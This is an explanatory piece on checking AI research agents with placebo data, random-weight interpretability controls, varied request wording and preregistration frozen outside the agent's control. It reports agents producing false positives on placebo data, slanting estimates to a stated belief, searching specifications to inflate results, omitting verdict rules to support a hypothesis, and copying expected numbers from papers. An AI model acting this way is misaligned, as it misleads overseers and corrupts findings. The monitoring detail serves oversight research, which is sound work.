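These figures count only p-values, but some agents warned their readers. More than half of the significant reports from the two Claude models had a warning in the opening that the finding failed in some way, for instance after correction for the number of tests, compared with 18% for Sol and 1% for Luna. An overseer who read the Claude reports would be misled less often than one who looked only at the p-values.

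The effect of the request's wording is harder to judge, because Gunsilius and colleagues report false-positive rates for essentially one request. Their other requests used real data, where the true effect is unknown. In one, they supplied data from a well-known minimum-wage study and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding". Sonnet declined to choose on that basis in 97% of runs, and it picked the same analysis about 90% of the time whether or not the result looked good. In another, they told agents to take a side on immigration, and neither Sonnet 5.5 nor Luna produced significant results to match. So Sonnet usually declined an explicit request to pick the strongest result, yet followed a vaguer one on the simulated data. The wording may not explain the difference, since the minimum-wage task also had a much narrower question. An overseer could test this by running the same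 placebo data with the original request and with a neutral one, such as "estimate the programme's effect on employment after 12 months".

Gunsilius and colleagues planted real effects too. In one set of 99 trials, the programme raised employment at 12 months by 6.2 percentage points, which in turn raised hours and earnings and lowered enrolment in training. Luna reported a significant finding in every trial, but in 12 of them the finding was about an outcome the programme had not changed. A test of employment at 12 months, chosen in advance, detected the effect in 79% of trials.

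### Networks with random weights

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, can build an unusually convenient placebo. Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The weights that control this process start out random, and training adjusts them. If researchers keep the network's design but replace the trained weights with random ones, the resulting network has learned nothing, so a method that seems to find learned concepts in it must be picking up something else.

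*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the usual analysis, they found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

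The paper's first example does much the same to BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Some correlations were significant, though the researchers say correcting for multiple tests would remove them.

Their other examples survive such a correction. They used probes, which are simple statistical models that try to read a property off a network's activations. Instead of asking only whether a probe did better than guessing, they trained the same probe on 100 copies of the network with random weights. They then calculated a p-value as

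(1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

The three tests gave different answers:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of trained BERT could tell positive reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the gap grew in the later layers.
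- **Parts of speech.** Probes could identify nouns, verbs and so on from the activations, but only the middle layers of trained BERT did significantly better than the random networks.
- **Geography.** Probes tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations when it read their names. Here the random networks kept the original model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each piece of a word before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After layers with random weights, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers improved on the embeddings slightly, and by the end the trained model was far ahead of the random ones.

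The input explains the sentiment result. A review that contains "terrible" differs from one that contains "wonderful" before the network does anything, and random layers preserve much of that difference. The probe detects information that is there, but this doesn't show that the network learned to work it out. In the geography test, the placebo result supports a weaker version of the original claim, because training added something to what was already in the embeddings.

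*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders, one of the field's most popular tools. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of components, called latents, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. Because a sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of latents, a language model writes the explanation of what makes each one active. A language model then judges whether new examples fit that explanation, and the score depends on how often it is right.

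The team trained autoencoders on language models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. As a further control, they replaced each word's embedding in the trained model with new random numbers every time the word appeared, so that no word had a stable representation.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest model. One latent from a random network was active on the word "tasks", whether the text was about cryptocurrency or mitochondria. The language model described it as covering nouns for tasks and responsibilities, which is accurate enough to earn a good score, even though finding the word "tasks" doesn't require a neural network.

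Defenders of sparse autoencoders have several replies, and Heap and colleagues accept some of them. The result counts against the score, not necessarily against the autoencoders. The trained and random models did differ in how many different words activated each latent. Latents in the random models mostly responded to one or a few words, while those in the later layers of the trained model responded to a wider range, and some of these still had good explanations. Defenders can also say that a random network preserves the structure of its input, so the autoencoder describes it correctly. That is a fair point about the tool, but it does not show that a high score reveals something the model learned.

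Earlier studies had found clear differences between trained and random networks, one in single-layer language models and another in models trained on board games. Heap and colleagues think the first result fits their own finding that the gap is wider in small models, and that board games are too unlike language for the second to be conclusive. Their experiments used one family of models, one collection of text and one language model to write the explanations, so other combinations might show a clearer difference between trained and random networks.

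Researchers can choose how much of a network to randomise, depending on what they want to learn. If they keep the embeddings and randomise the rest, as in the geography test, they learn what the layers add to the embeddings. If they randomise a single block of layers, they learn whether the finding depends on that block. They can also use a partly trained copy to learn when in training a feature appeared. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many such tests need no retraining and very little compute.

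An overseer can likewise give a research agent a network with random weights and ask for a report on the concepts the network has learned. The agent should probably receive only the activations, since a language model with random weights produces gibberish, which would reveal that it is untrained.

An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network with two parts, A and B, that each copy the input, and an output that switches on if either part does. A researcher can show that A fully explains the output by removing B, or show the same for B by removing A. Neither explanation is noise, and comparing the network with random ones gives no reason to prefer either. Researchers can find both routes only by testing what happens when A or B is forced to a particular value.

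### What placebo runs can miss

An agent that suspects a test may behave more carefully than usual, which would make its false-positive rate look too low. In the minimum-wage task, Sonnet named the original study's authors in 19% of sessions, and in 11% after Gunsilius and colleagues had disguised the variable names, scales and years. Sonnet repeated its original analysis in about 77% of runs with the disguised data, down from 90%, but this rate still did not depend on whether the result looked good. Recognising the data therefore probably does not explain its restraint in that task. For the three studies with placebo treatments, the team searched the logs of more than 24,000 sessions and found no mention of the authors or titles. But an agent could suspect that a treatment is fake without knowing which study the data came from, and without writing its suspicion down. To make suspicion less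 likely, an overseer can use permuted real data, which are harder to spot than simulated data, and mix placebo tasks in with ordinary work.

The rates also go out of date. The four models in the table range from 54% to 98% on the same task, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's, even when both come from the same company. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on immigration research, an older version of Sonnet slanted its results towards the political view it had been given, but Sonnet 5.5 did not. An overseer has to run the placebos again after switching to a new model or substantially changing the instructions or tools.

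The most important limit of a placebo run is that it only detects flaws that are present in the placebo. Suppose an agent tests whether a new training method makes a model more honest, and another AI model scores the answers. The scoring model gives longer answers higher scores, and the new method makes answers longer but no more honest. The agent will report an improvement that is an artefact. A placebo run that compares two copies of the same model won't reveal this bias, because both copies' answers are equally long on average. The agent could pass hundreds of these runs and still get the real comparison wrong.

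Alexander made a similar point about Bem's meta-analysis. Larger samples, stricter thresholds and searches for unpublished studies guard against mistaking noise for a signal, but if the experiment itself is flawed, a larger sample only makes the false signal clearer. If psi does not exist, parapsychology as a whole would reveal such flaws because its researchers run real experiments with real equipment and people, while shuffling a column of data usually won't reveal them. An overseer who suspects a particular flaw can build it into the placebo, for example by padding one copy's answers with harmless extra sentences and checking whether the agent reports a gain in honesty.

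## Check whether the result depends on who asks for it

People who ask a research agent whether a new training method works usually hope that it does, and they often say so in the request. If the agent would have given a doubter a different answer, its report partly reflects the request. An overseer can check this by giving the agent the same task several times and changing only the belief or hope expressed in the request. In 1995 two researchers, a sceptic and a believer, tried something similar with people by each running the same psi experiment.

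### The staring experiments

Most people say they have at some time felt stared at, then turned round and found that somebody was staring at them. Parapsychologists have tested whether psi could be responsible. Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, had run such experiments and found no effect, while Marilyn Schlitz, who thinks psi is real, had found a significant one. To learn why their results differed, they planned a joint experiment, described in *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* (Wiseman and Schlitz, 1997).

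Each experimenter tested 16 people in Wiseman's laboratory at the University of Hertfordshire, using the same equipment and procedure. The participant sat with electrodes on two fingers, which recorded electrodermal activity, the changes in the skin's electrical resistance that accompany arousal. The experimenter sat in another room about 20 metres away and could see the participant on a television screen. Each session had 32 periods of 30 seconds. The experimenter stared at the screen in half of them and looked away in the other half. A colleague had prepared sheets with the periods in random order, and the experimenter picked one only after leaving the participant.

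Schlitz's participants had significantly higher electrodermal activity when she was staring (p = 0.04). Wiseman's did not (p = 0.64).

When Wiseman and Schlitz compared their two groups directly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). One p-value below 0.05 and another far above it can easily come from groups that differ only by chance. The evidence is therefore weaker than Alexander suggests in *The Control Group Is Out Of Control*, where he takes it to mean that the choice of experimenter completely changed the result. Most participants went to whichever experimenter was free, although Alexander says that the experimenters divided the sessions at random.

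The pair ran two more joint studies. The Parapsychological Association's *Proceedings of Presented Papers* (2005) include an early report of the third study, with figures for all three. In the table, an effect size of zero means that staring made no difference. These effect sizes are on a different scale from Bem's *d*.

| Joint study | People tested by each | Effect for Schlitz | Effect for Wiseman |
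|---|---|---|---|
| First, at Wiseman's laboratory | 16 | 0.50 (p = 0.04) | 0.11 (p = 0.64) |
| Second, at Schlitz's laboratory | 35 | 0.33 (p = 0.05) | 0.07 (p = 0.69) |
| Third, sessions that one person ran alone | 25 and 26 | −0.03 (p = 0.87) | −0.07 (p = 0.72) |

In the first two studies, the same person welcomed the participant and did the staring, so nobody could tell which of these mattered. In the third, the researchers separated the two roles. They randomly assigned each of the 100 participants to be welcomed by either Schlitz or Wiseman and stared at by either one. If Schlitz's earlier results came from how she talked to people or how she stared, participants should have reacted more to staring when she had that role. It made no significant difference who did the welcoming (p = 0.50) or the staring (p = 0.64).

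### Competing explanations

*Of two minds* (Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, 2006), which reports the third study, leaves two possibilities open. The first two results may have come from chance or a subtle artefact, or the effect may have been real and disrupted by something about the third study.

Schlitz's first two results would both be significant by chance about once in 400 attempts, which is unlikely but not extraordinary in a field that has run so many experiments. The two results may also conflict, because the Psi Encyclopedia's *Experimenter Effects in Psi Research* says it is unclear whether staring raised or lowered arousal in the second study. However, the third study had only 25 people in the group that Schlitz both welcomed and stared at, and an effect as large as her earlier ones would have reached significance in a group of that size only about half the time.

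An artefact in the equipment should have affected both experimenters' sessions. Fraud was possible, but each of them copied everyone's data at the end of every day, and they found no sign of it. Some parapsychologists think experimenters influence results with their own psi. The Psi Encyclopedia suggests that Wiseman's negative psi cancelled out Schlitz's positive psi in the third study, where both took part in many sessions. This fits the results but adds an assumption after the fact.

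The "same procedure" also left room for large differences in how the experimenters behaved. In interviews published in German translation in *Stillschweigendes Wissen in der Remote Staring-Forschung* (Watt, Wiseman and Schlitz, 2005), Schlitz said that she prayed before sessions, told participants that earlier research suggested the effect was real, and tried to learn what would provoke them. While staring, she moved her hands and said their names. Wiseman described himself as businesslike and found the staring extremely boring. These differences might explain why one group was more relaxed or hopeful, but not, by any ordinary means, why Schlitz's participants would react only while she was staring, because the participants did not know when that was.

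Wiseman and Schlitz differed in many ways besides their beliefs, so their experiments could not isolate the effect of belief. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal got closer by controlling what people expected. As *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* recounts, he told teachers that a test had identified pupils about to make great intellectual progress. He had picked the pupils at random, but their measured intelligence rose. He also sent laboratories identical rats that he described as either bright or dull, and the "bright" ones learned better. Across 345 studies, he found expectancy effect sizes from 0.15 to 1.7, depending on the type of experiment.

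Parapsychologists who manipulated expectations got mixed results. The Psi Encyclopedia describes two experiments by Taddonio, who told some student experimenters that a psi test usually produced high scores and others that it usually produced low ones. In both experiments, the scores moved in the direction the students had been led to expect. Watt and Brady gave participants optimistic or pessimistic accounts of earlier results and found no significant difference.

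### Giving agents opposite beliefs

With agents, an overseer can change only the stated belief and repeat the experiment hundreds of times. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) did this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* with four questions on which human researchers have disagreed: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

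Each question had two opposing personas, each a short paragraph stating a belief that some real researchers hold. Every agent also received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result. The agents were copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. Each agent tried ten specifications, or versions of the statistical analysis, in each of ten rounds. It could see all its earlier results, and it then chose one of the 100 specifications to report. Twenty agents worked with each persona on each question, which gave 160 reports. The comparisons below use the 137 that passed a review of their methods.

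The two personas led to different conclusions on all four questions. For immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with 42 human research teams that had already analysed the same survey data and whose views on the subject were known. The estimates of the pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differed on average by 0.028, meaning 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The agents' estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. The agents' gap in statistical significance was nearly nine times the human one.

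When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes, the gap shrank to 0.008 but was still highly significant. Part of the disagreement therefore came from the agents' choices, whatever the truth about immigration. The gap was probably larger in the real data because the results depended more on which measure of immigration the agents chose. Analyses of how many immigrants live in a country mostly gave negative estimates, while analyses of how many had recently arrived tended to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration persona used recent arrivals more often.

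In the logs, the two personas produced almost the same average estimate in the first round. The averages moved apart over the next nine rounds as agents used what they had already seen to decide what to try next, which Miao and colleagues call exploration. The gap widened again when each agent picked one specification to report, which they call selection. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

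Two agents each ran a simple analysis and found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The one with the anti-immigration persona treated this as a result. The one with the pro-immigration persona suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate, and planned to adjust for them. It had a good reason to do so, and an overseer reading only that log would have little cause to object. The problem is that the other agent had the same numbers and did not look for the same flaw.

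An overseer who averages the results of all the specifications in an agent's log removes the effect of selection but not of exploration, because the agent's persona has already influenced which specifications are in the log.

### Asking for a significant result

A user may also want a significant result without caring about its direction. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, tested this in 640 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agents analysed data from four published political-science studies that had found little or no effect. The researchers combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure, ranging from none to a request worded to make the agent search for a large estimate.

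Balani and Panda (2026) write in *Reporting Under Pressure* that both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary requests. When the user asked outright for significant results, the agents refused, calling this scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. The estimates changed when the user described a search through many specifications as a way of reporting uncertainty. Both agents then searched systematically, and they inflated the estimates most in the studies whose designs left the most choices open.

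It is improper to run many specifications and report the most extreme estimate as the finding. An agent will find a request to do this hard to recognise as misuse, since careful researchers also run many specifications to see how much an estimate depends on them. An overseer who sees an agent refuse a crude request to p-hack has therefore learned little about how it will respond to one that sounds more respectable.

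### When the numbers stay the same and the verdict changes

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration question as Miao and colleagues but got a different result. They gave it to Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5). Each agent wrote a plan, analysed the data and stated whether the evidence supported the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent did 20 runs with a neutral request and 20 with a request that described it as a researcher who strongly believed the hypothesis.

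The stated belief changed which methods the agents used but hardly affected their estimates. Both agents' average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, away from the stated belief. Runs whose verdict supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. Chance could easily produce changes of that size in 20 runs.

In a third set of runs, the researchers told the agents to look through defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex in 5, up from 3. But the estimates had changed little. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, which was within the range of chance.

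Alizadeh and colleagues read the plans and conclusions to see how similar numbers had led to such different verdicts. When asked neutrally, Claude Code included an explicit rule for the verdict in 11 of 20 plans, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significantly negative, and cited such a rule in 10 conclusions. When asked to select supporting results, it included a rule in 8 plans and cited one in only 2 conclusions. It rarely weakened a rule it had already written. More often it left the rule out, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without one supported the hypothesis. In one run, it introduced a new standard after seeing the results, counting how many estimates pointed in the predicted direction regardless of significance.

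The human teams in the same data showed the opposite pattern. The teams most opposed to immigration had a more negative average estimate than neutral teams (−0.013 against −0.001), but in each group 2 of 24 teams declared support for the hypothesis. Nobody had told the human teams to select supporting results, so they can be compared only with the agents' runs with a stated belief.

An agent can also change its verdict on whether a task is possible. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to reproduce published results from the original data and code. Of the 221 tasks, 10 were impossible because data or code was missing. When given only the data and code, both agents correctly identified all 10 as impossible in each of three runs.

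Adding the published paper to the materials reduced this to 63% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, because the agents sometimes copied the expected number from the paper. When the researchers also asked the agents to favour results that matched the paper, Codex fell to 60% but Claude Code rose to 70%. Knowing the expected answer seems to have misled Claude Code, and asking it to match that answer did no visible further harm. These percentages are rough because there were only 10 impossible tasks. On the full set of tasks, both agents were at least as accurate with the request as with the original materials.

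Balani and Panda left out the analysis and studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear, in reporting alone. They gave a language model a summary of statistical results, so it had no specifications to choose between, and asked it to explain what the data showed. The four summaries described a clear effect, an apparent effect that another variable explained, a large study with no effect, and a study too small to settle the question. They paired each summary with a neutral request, a request for honesty, a demand for harsh criticism, and a request for the strongest case that the results meant something, and collected 30 responses for each combination.

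Another language model compared each response with the correct interpretation. The table shows how often it judged that the response got the main conclusion wrong.

| Results in the summary | Neutral | Honest | Harshly critical | Seeking significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Effect explained by another variable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Large study, no effect | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
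| Study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

The harshly critical request did the most damage. It led the model to find reasons to distrust a real and consistent effect, though the model did not invent numbers. Most of the responses behind the 100% in the last column said that the small study had credibly shown no effect, rather than claiming a positive result. The study could not show whether there was an effect. The judging model found that only 5 of all 480 responses made the results sound better than they were.

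Tone changed more often than content. Even where another variable explained the effect and no response got the conclusion wrong, 83% of the responses to the critical request had a noticeably more negative tone. But that request told the model to look only for weaknesses, so the user had partly asked for a one-sided report. The percentages also come from repeated runs on only four summaries, and a different clear effect might have held up better under the criticism.

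### Why the studies disagree

Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief was enough to change an agent's estimates, while Alizadeh and colleagues, using the same question and survey, found that it was not. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results, but nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

One difference is that Miao and colleagues compared estimates made under two opposite beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared estimates made under one belief with those from a neutral request. If each belief pushes estimates about equally far from neutral, the second comparison will show only half the gap. The neutral estimates were also already slightly negative, the direction the belief favoured.

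The agents also had different opportunities to react to their results. Agents in the first experiment had to run ten rounds of analysis while seeing the earlier results, and their personas made almost no difference until after the first round. Agents in the second wrote a plan before starting and decided how much analysis to run. The freedom to choose what to measure seems less important, since Miao and colleagues found a similar gap when they fixed the quantity that every agent had to estimate.

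The choice of outcome also matters. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, which hides any tendency to headline the most convenient one. Miao and colleagues looked at the one specification that each agent chose to report. Neither measure would show whether an agent drew a misleading conclusion from sound estimates.

Finally, Codex and Claude Code responded very differently to the same request to select supporting results. Two versions of Sonnet also differed in Gunsilius and colleagues' immigration experiment. However, Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Codex running GPT-5.4, so the disagreement is not simply between one company's models and another's. As with placebo runs, the overseer has to test the agent that produced the finding, on the same kind of task.

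### A protocol with three versions of one request

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a language model more honest. The overseer writes three versions of the original request. The neutral version asks whether the method affects honesty. The hopeful version adds a sentence saying the team believes it does and would be pleased to see this confirmed. The sceptical version adds a sentence of similar length saying the team doubts it and expects to find nothing. The overseer doesn't tell the agent to search for support or attack the result in any version, because that would test whether the agent follows instructions, not whether the team's belief influences it. If the original request was worded differently from all three, the overseer should include it as a fourth version.

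Everything else stays the same, and each run starts in a new session with no memory of the others. The overseer fixes the wording and the number of runs in advance, because trying many wordings and reporting only the one that sways the agent would be another form of p-hacking.

Twenty runs of each version will reveal only a large effect. If the sceptical version leads to a positive verdict in 2 of 20 runs, the hopeful version must do so in at least 9 of 20 for the difference to be significant. With 100 runs of each, a rise from 10 to 22 is enough. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 per run, so 60 runs of a similar analysis would cost about $100. Experiments that involve training models would cost far more, but the overseer can often reuse the trained models and repeat only the evaluation and analysis.

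For each run, the overseer records all the estimates in the log, the estimate in the headline, and the verdict in words. Whoever classifies the verdicts should not know which request led to which report. The overseer then compares the results from the different requests directly. As the first staring experiment showed, a significant result in the hopeful runs and none in the sceptical runs is not enough to show that the request affected the result.

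What to conclude depends on where the versions differ:

- **All the estimates differ.** The stated belief affected which analyses the agent tried. The overseer should set the original finding aside until an agent has run an analysis that someone fixed before seeing any results.
- **Only the headline estimates differ.** The agent tried similar analyses but chose between them according to the request. The overseer can go back to the full set of estimates and see whether most of them support the finding. The m-value that Miao and colleagues propose is one way to measure how unusual the headline is.
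- **Only the verdicts differ.** The numbers may still be usable. The overseer should ignore the agent's wording and apply a single decision rule to the estimates from every version.
- **Nothing differs.** The finding does not seem to depend on this particular wish, at least not by more than the number of runs could detect. It may still be false, because a flaw such as a scoring model that prefers long answers would affect all three versions alike.

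If the versions disagree, the overseer can find out which is most accurate by running all three on a placebo dataset and on one with a planted effect, since the right answer is known for both. The sceptical version could be wrong, because the harshly critical request in Balani and Panda's experiment made a model reject a real effect almost every time, and milder doubt could have a similar influence. The neutral version could also be biased, since an agent may assume that anyone who asks about a new method hopes it works.

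The third staring study suggests a further step when one agent analyses the data and another writes the report. The overseer can give the hopeful request to the first agent and the sceptical request to the second, then swap them, and also run both agents with the same request. If the verdict changes with the writing agent's request, the overseer can keep the analysis and replace the report. If it changes with the analysing agent's request, someone has to redo the analysis.

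## Fix the analysis plan before any result is seen

In preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses, methods and analyses in a fixed, dated document before seeing any results. This keeps them from switching to another analysis because of how the results turned out, and readers can later compare the report with the document.

### What the plan has to settle

An analysis plan prevents false positives only if it settles the choices that could produce them. "We will test whether students can anticipate erotic pictures" leaves almost all of those choices open. For Bem's first experiment, a useful plan would have specified that the main test covered only the erotic pictures, that hits had to exceed 50%, not just differ from it, that 100 students would take part, and that all of them would see the same mix of pictures. It would also have specified which sessions Bem would discard and what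 p-value would count as success.

Researchers can preregister in two ways. With a study registry, they deposit the plan in a public archive, run the study and then try to publish the results. With a registered report, they send the plan to a journal, whose reviewers judge the question and methods before any data exist. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the result. This removes the main reason for hiding a failure, and the reviewers can ask for a better design before the study starts.

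### Parapsychology's early start

Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, proposed registered reports in a 1974 lecture. He wanted researchers to write the whole paper except for the results, and editors to promise publication "regardless of the outcome of the experiment". He and a colleague, Sybo Schouten, founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which published registered reports alongside ordinary papers from 1976 until about 1993. In 2013, *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to offer them.

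In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) compared the two kinds of paper. Two of them counted the formal hypotheses and the significant results after an assistant had removed the front pages, which showed which papers were registered reports. In the registered reports, 11 of 131 hypotheses (8.4%) were significant, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the other papers. Neither the topic nor the date of publication explained the gap. Even if psi does not exist, 131 independent and properly run tests would produce 11 or more significant results about 6% of the time, so the registered reports contain little that needs an explanation other than chance. However, the journal does not seem to have kept the original plans, so nobody can check how closely the experimenters followed them.

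A second comparison is the study registry that opened in 2012 at the University of Edinburgh's Koestler Parapsychology Unit. *Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry* (Watt and Kennedy, 2015) describes it as public and independent of any journal. Researchers must say whether their study is exploratory or confirmatory. A confirmatory study tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, and its plan must specify details such as one- or two-tailed tests, rules for excluding data, and what will count as evidence. The administrators review these plans and have asked for changes to almost all of them. Researchers cannot alter or withdraw a plan after testing starts.

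Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, examined the 38 confirmatory studies with results posted by November 2025, which contained 42 experiments and 100 hypotheses. For comparison, they searched the same years of the nine journals that had published any of these studies and found 71 papers without preregistration, containing 93 experiments and 204 hypotheses. They left out pilot and exploratory work, and experiments that the original researchers thought were undermined by an artefact.

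The results supported 16 of the 100 preregistered hypotheses (16%) and 95 of the 204 that were not preregistered (46.6%). They supported at least one hypothesis in 14 of the 42 preregistered experiments (33%) and in 59 of the 93 others (63%).

Researchers chose whether to register, and those who did may have run larger or more careful experiments. The registry could also include unpublished results, whereas every study in the other group had appeared in a journal, so part of the gap may come from unpublished failures rather than p-hacking. Wiseman and Watt took the hypotheses from the registration documents, so they knew which group they were counting, and Watt helps to run the registry. They describe their analyses as exploratory and their findings as "indicative rather than definitive".

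### Why 16% and not 5%

If psi does not exist and the plans left no choices open, about 5 of the 100 preregistered hypotheses should have succeeded. The 95% interval around the actual rate runs from 9% to 25%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Hypotheses tested on the same people tend to succeed together, but the successes were not concentrated in a few experiments. Of the 42 experiments, 14 had a significant result, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

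Missing studies may account for part of the excess, since people may be slower to report failures. Of the 53 confirmatory studies on the registry, eight had not yet returned results and researchers had discontinued another five. But even if those 13 had each tested as many hypotheses as the others and found nothing, the overall rate of significant results would still have been about 12%.

Some researchers may have departed from their plans. In about a third of preregistered clinical trials, the main outcome in the published paper differs from the registered one, and Wiseman and Watt did not check for such changes. The experiments may also have had flaws, such as poor randomisation or ordinary sensory cues that gave away the answer. Fraud is also possible, or psi may be real but so weak that most experiments fail to detect it. We cannot tell from the rate alone which explanation is right,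 because a flawed experiment and a weak real effect can both produce more than 5% significant results.

### Preregistration in mainstream psychology

Wiseman and Watt cite three comparisons in psychology that found fewer positive results in preregistered work. Scheel and colleagues (2021) looked at registered reports, while Toth and colleagues (2021) and Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, included both registered reports and other preregistered studies. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) left out registered reports and found no such difference.

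| Comparison | Type of preregistration | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseman and colleagues (parapsychology) | Registered reports | 8% | 28% |
| Wiseman and Watt (parapsychology) | Registry with review | 16% | 47% |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both | 64% | 79% |
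| van den Akker and colleagues | Registries only | 69% | 68% |

The percentages in different rows are not directly comparable because some teams counted only the first or main hypothesis in each paper, while others counted all of them.

Other fields also give mixed results. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviews 515 studies linking the brain to psychological traits. Only 26 mentioned a preregistration, and 81% of those reported at least one significant effect, compared with 97% of the rest. Wiseman and colleagues describe a larger drop in trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, where 57% found a significant effect before preregistration was required and 8% did afterwards. Because the rule applied to everyone, the drop can't be due to careful researchers choosing to register, though other things may have changed over the same years. A broader study of clinical trials found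 no difference between registered and unregistered ones.

Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics. The median sample was 216 participants in the preregistered studies and 116 in the others. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the findings.

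Wiseman and Watt suggest that the reason is a lack of scrutiny. Researchers can usually post a vague plan to a large psychology registry without anyone reviewing it, and a plan that leaves the outcome or exclusions open changes little. This is plausible, but publication bias could also explain the result. The preregistered studies in the comparison had all earned a prize or badge given only to published papers, so registered studies that found nothing may never have entered the sample. At the Edinburgh registry, administrators review the plans, and researchers cannot hide a study once it is registered. An overseer of agents can do the same by having someone review each plan and keeping a record of every plan, including those that led to nothing.

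### Freeze the plan outside the agent's control

An agent can run an analysis, write a plan that predicts what it found, and register the plan, all within minutes. The date on the plan will be accurate but won't show that the plan came before the result. Human researchers can cheat this way too, but collecting data from people takes time and leaves its own records.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) discusses this problem for experiments on AI agents. In one demonstration, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people usually show. Vaccaro argues, against some economists, that preregistration still matters when an experiment costs a dollar and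 takes 30 seconds, because the low cost makes it so easy to search for a result. Publishing the code does not solve this, because readers can rerun only the version that the researcher chose to publish.

Vaccaro's template asks researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data and to disclose their pilot work. An overseer doesn't have to rely on an agent's word for either:

1. The agent receives the question, a description of the variables, and pilot data that will play no part in the test.
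2. It writes the plan and the analysis code, and tries out the code on the pilot data.
3. A reviewer looks for choices that the plan leaves open and checks that the code matches the plan.
4. The overseer's system stores both where the agent cannot edit them. It records the date and a hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file, which will no longer match if anyone changes the file.
5. Only then does the system open the real data and run the frozen code.
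6. If the agent changes the plan after that, the system saves the new version separately and labels its results exploratory.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, built such a system for brain imaging. A language model writes the plan, and the system hashes it before reading any outcome data. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and applies five fixed checks to decide whether the agent may report the finding. The language model gets the results only to write a summary, and the system discards any number in the summary that does not match the record.

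*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which AI agents looked for ways to train faults such as deception out of language models. Before training a model, an agent had to write a "mini-paper" covering its motivation, related work, training method, data and settings, but no results. The system froze this text under a permanent identifier and later published it unchanged with the result, so the agent could not invent a new rationale after seeing the score.

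One monitoring model checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as using test data. Another compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed or if the mini-paper left out an important detail. If the agent edited the code after approval, the evaluator would not score the method until the monitors had approved it again. The operating system kept the held-out test data in an account that the agents could not read.

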